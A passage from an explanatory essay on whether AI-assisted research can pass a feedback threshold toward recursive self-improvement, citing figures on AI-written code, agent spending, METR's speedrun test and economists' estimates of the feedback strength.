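At *k* = 1, the feedback threshold, the series has no finite total. In practice, the growth would continue until something else ran short.

The feedback still helps below the threshold. When *k* is 0.5, it doubles what people achieve. This threshold therefore differs from the missing idea, without which Deutsch thinks nothing counts as progress. Raising *k* is progress in itself, although most of the benefit comes late. Going from 0 to 0.5 adds one advance to the total, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. Someone watching only the total could easily conclude that raising *k* to 0.5 had achieved very little.

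### How much AI now helps AI research

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from under 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic also reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its staff estimated their productivity had risen roughly fourfold. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models for the estimate.

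Despite this, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers one way to explain the gap. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps a person pick apples but can reach only the low ones. If a tree has 80 low apples that take a person one minute each and 20 high ones that take 20 minutes each, the person needs 480 minutes to pick them all. A robot that picks every low apple picks 80% of the apples but saves only 80 minutes, so the person finishes 1.2 times as fast.

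METR tested this idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already greatly improved, with up to $10,000 each to spend. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a gain of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. People had already found the easy improvements, so the test was severe, but it was also representative of work at the frontier.

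The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find agents worth paying for, but not how much they discover with them. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

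### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, combines figures like these into a rough estimate of how close the field is to the feedback threshold. Better ideas get harder to find, so AI has to make research more productive just to keep up the present rate of progress. The estimate works roughly like this:

1. Methods have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort, counting both people and computing, has also tripled. So each tripling of efficiency needs about three times as much research effort to follow it.
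2. A tripling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points.
3. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, seven points make it about 2.7 times as productive. That is close to the threefold increase required, so progress could nearly sustain itself without more people or chips.
4. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the true gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents arrived. Seven points then make research only about 1.8 times as productive.

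In Turing's pile analogy, *k* is about 0.6. If it stayed there, progress would eventually be about two and a half times as fast as it would be with the same growth in people and chips but no help from AI. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the feedback has been getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

The estimate of *k* depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Anson Ho's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, raises *k* to about 1.2, which is past the threshold. That is probably too high, because a tenfold gain in methods would account for the entire recent rise in the index, leaving none to be explained by the growth in training computing. It is just as possible that the original estimate is too high. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing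 devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have risen faster than the estimate assumes, which would mean each unit of effort achieves less.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want companies to publish more data, including how much they spend on people, experiments and running AI agents. This would let outsiders follow *k* from year to year. Lenat's team never published comparable data for Cyc's crossover.

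Even if *k* passed 1, it might not stay there. Suppose training a model takes 50 hours of one process and 50 of another, and AI can speed up only the second. Making the second process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but speeding it up further can never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and his colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at, and progress then slows until the rest improves. Research could also run short of data, of chips for experiments, or of people with good judgement about what to try.

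They also consider that AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Finding a faster way to train a network suits current AI because a program can measure whether each attempt worked. Much other work can't be measured this way. Feedback could therefore pass the threshold and produce an extremely capable optimiser that still couldn't do most of what people do. If Deutsch is right, it would be no closer to having ideas of its own, though researchers looking for the missing idea could use it to test their own ideas much faster.
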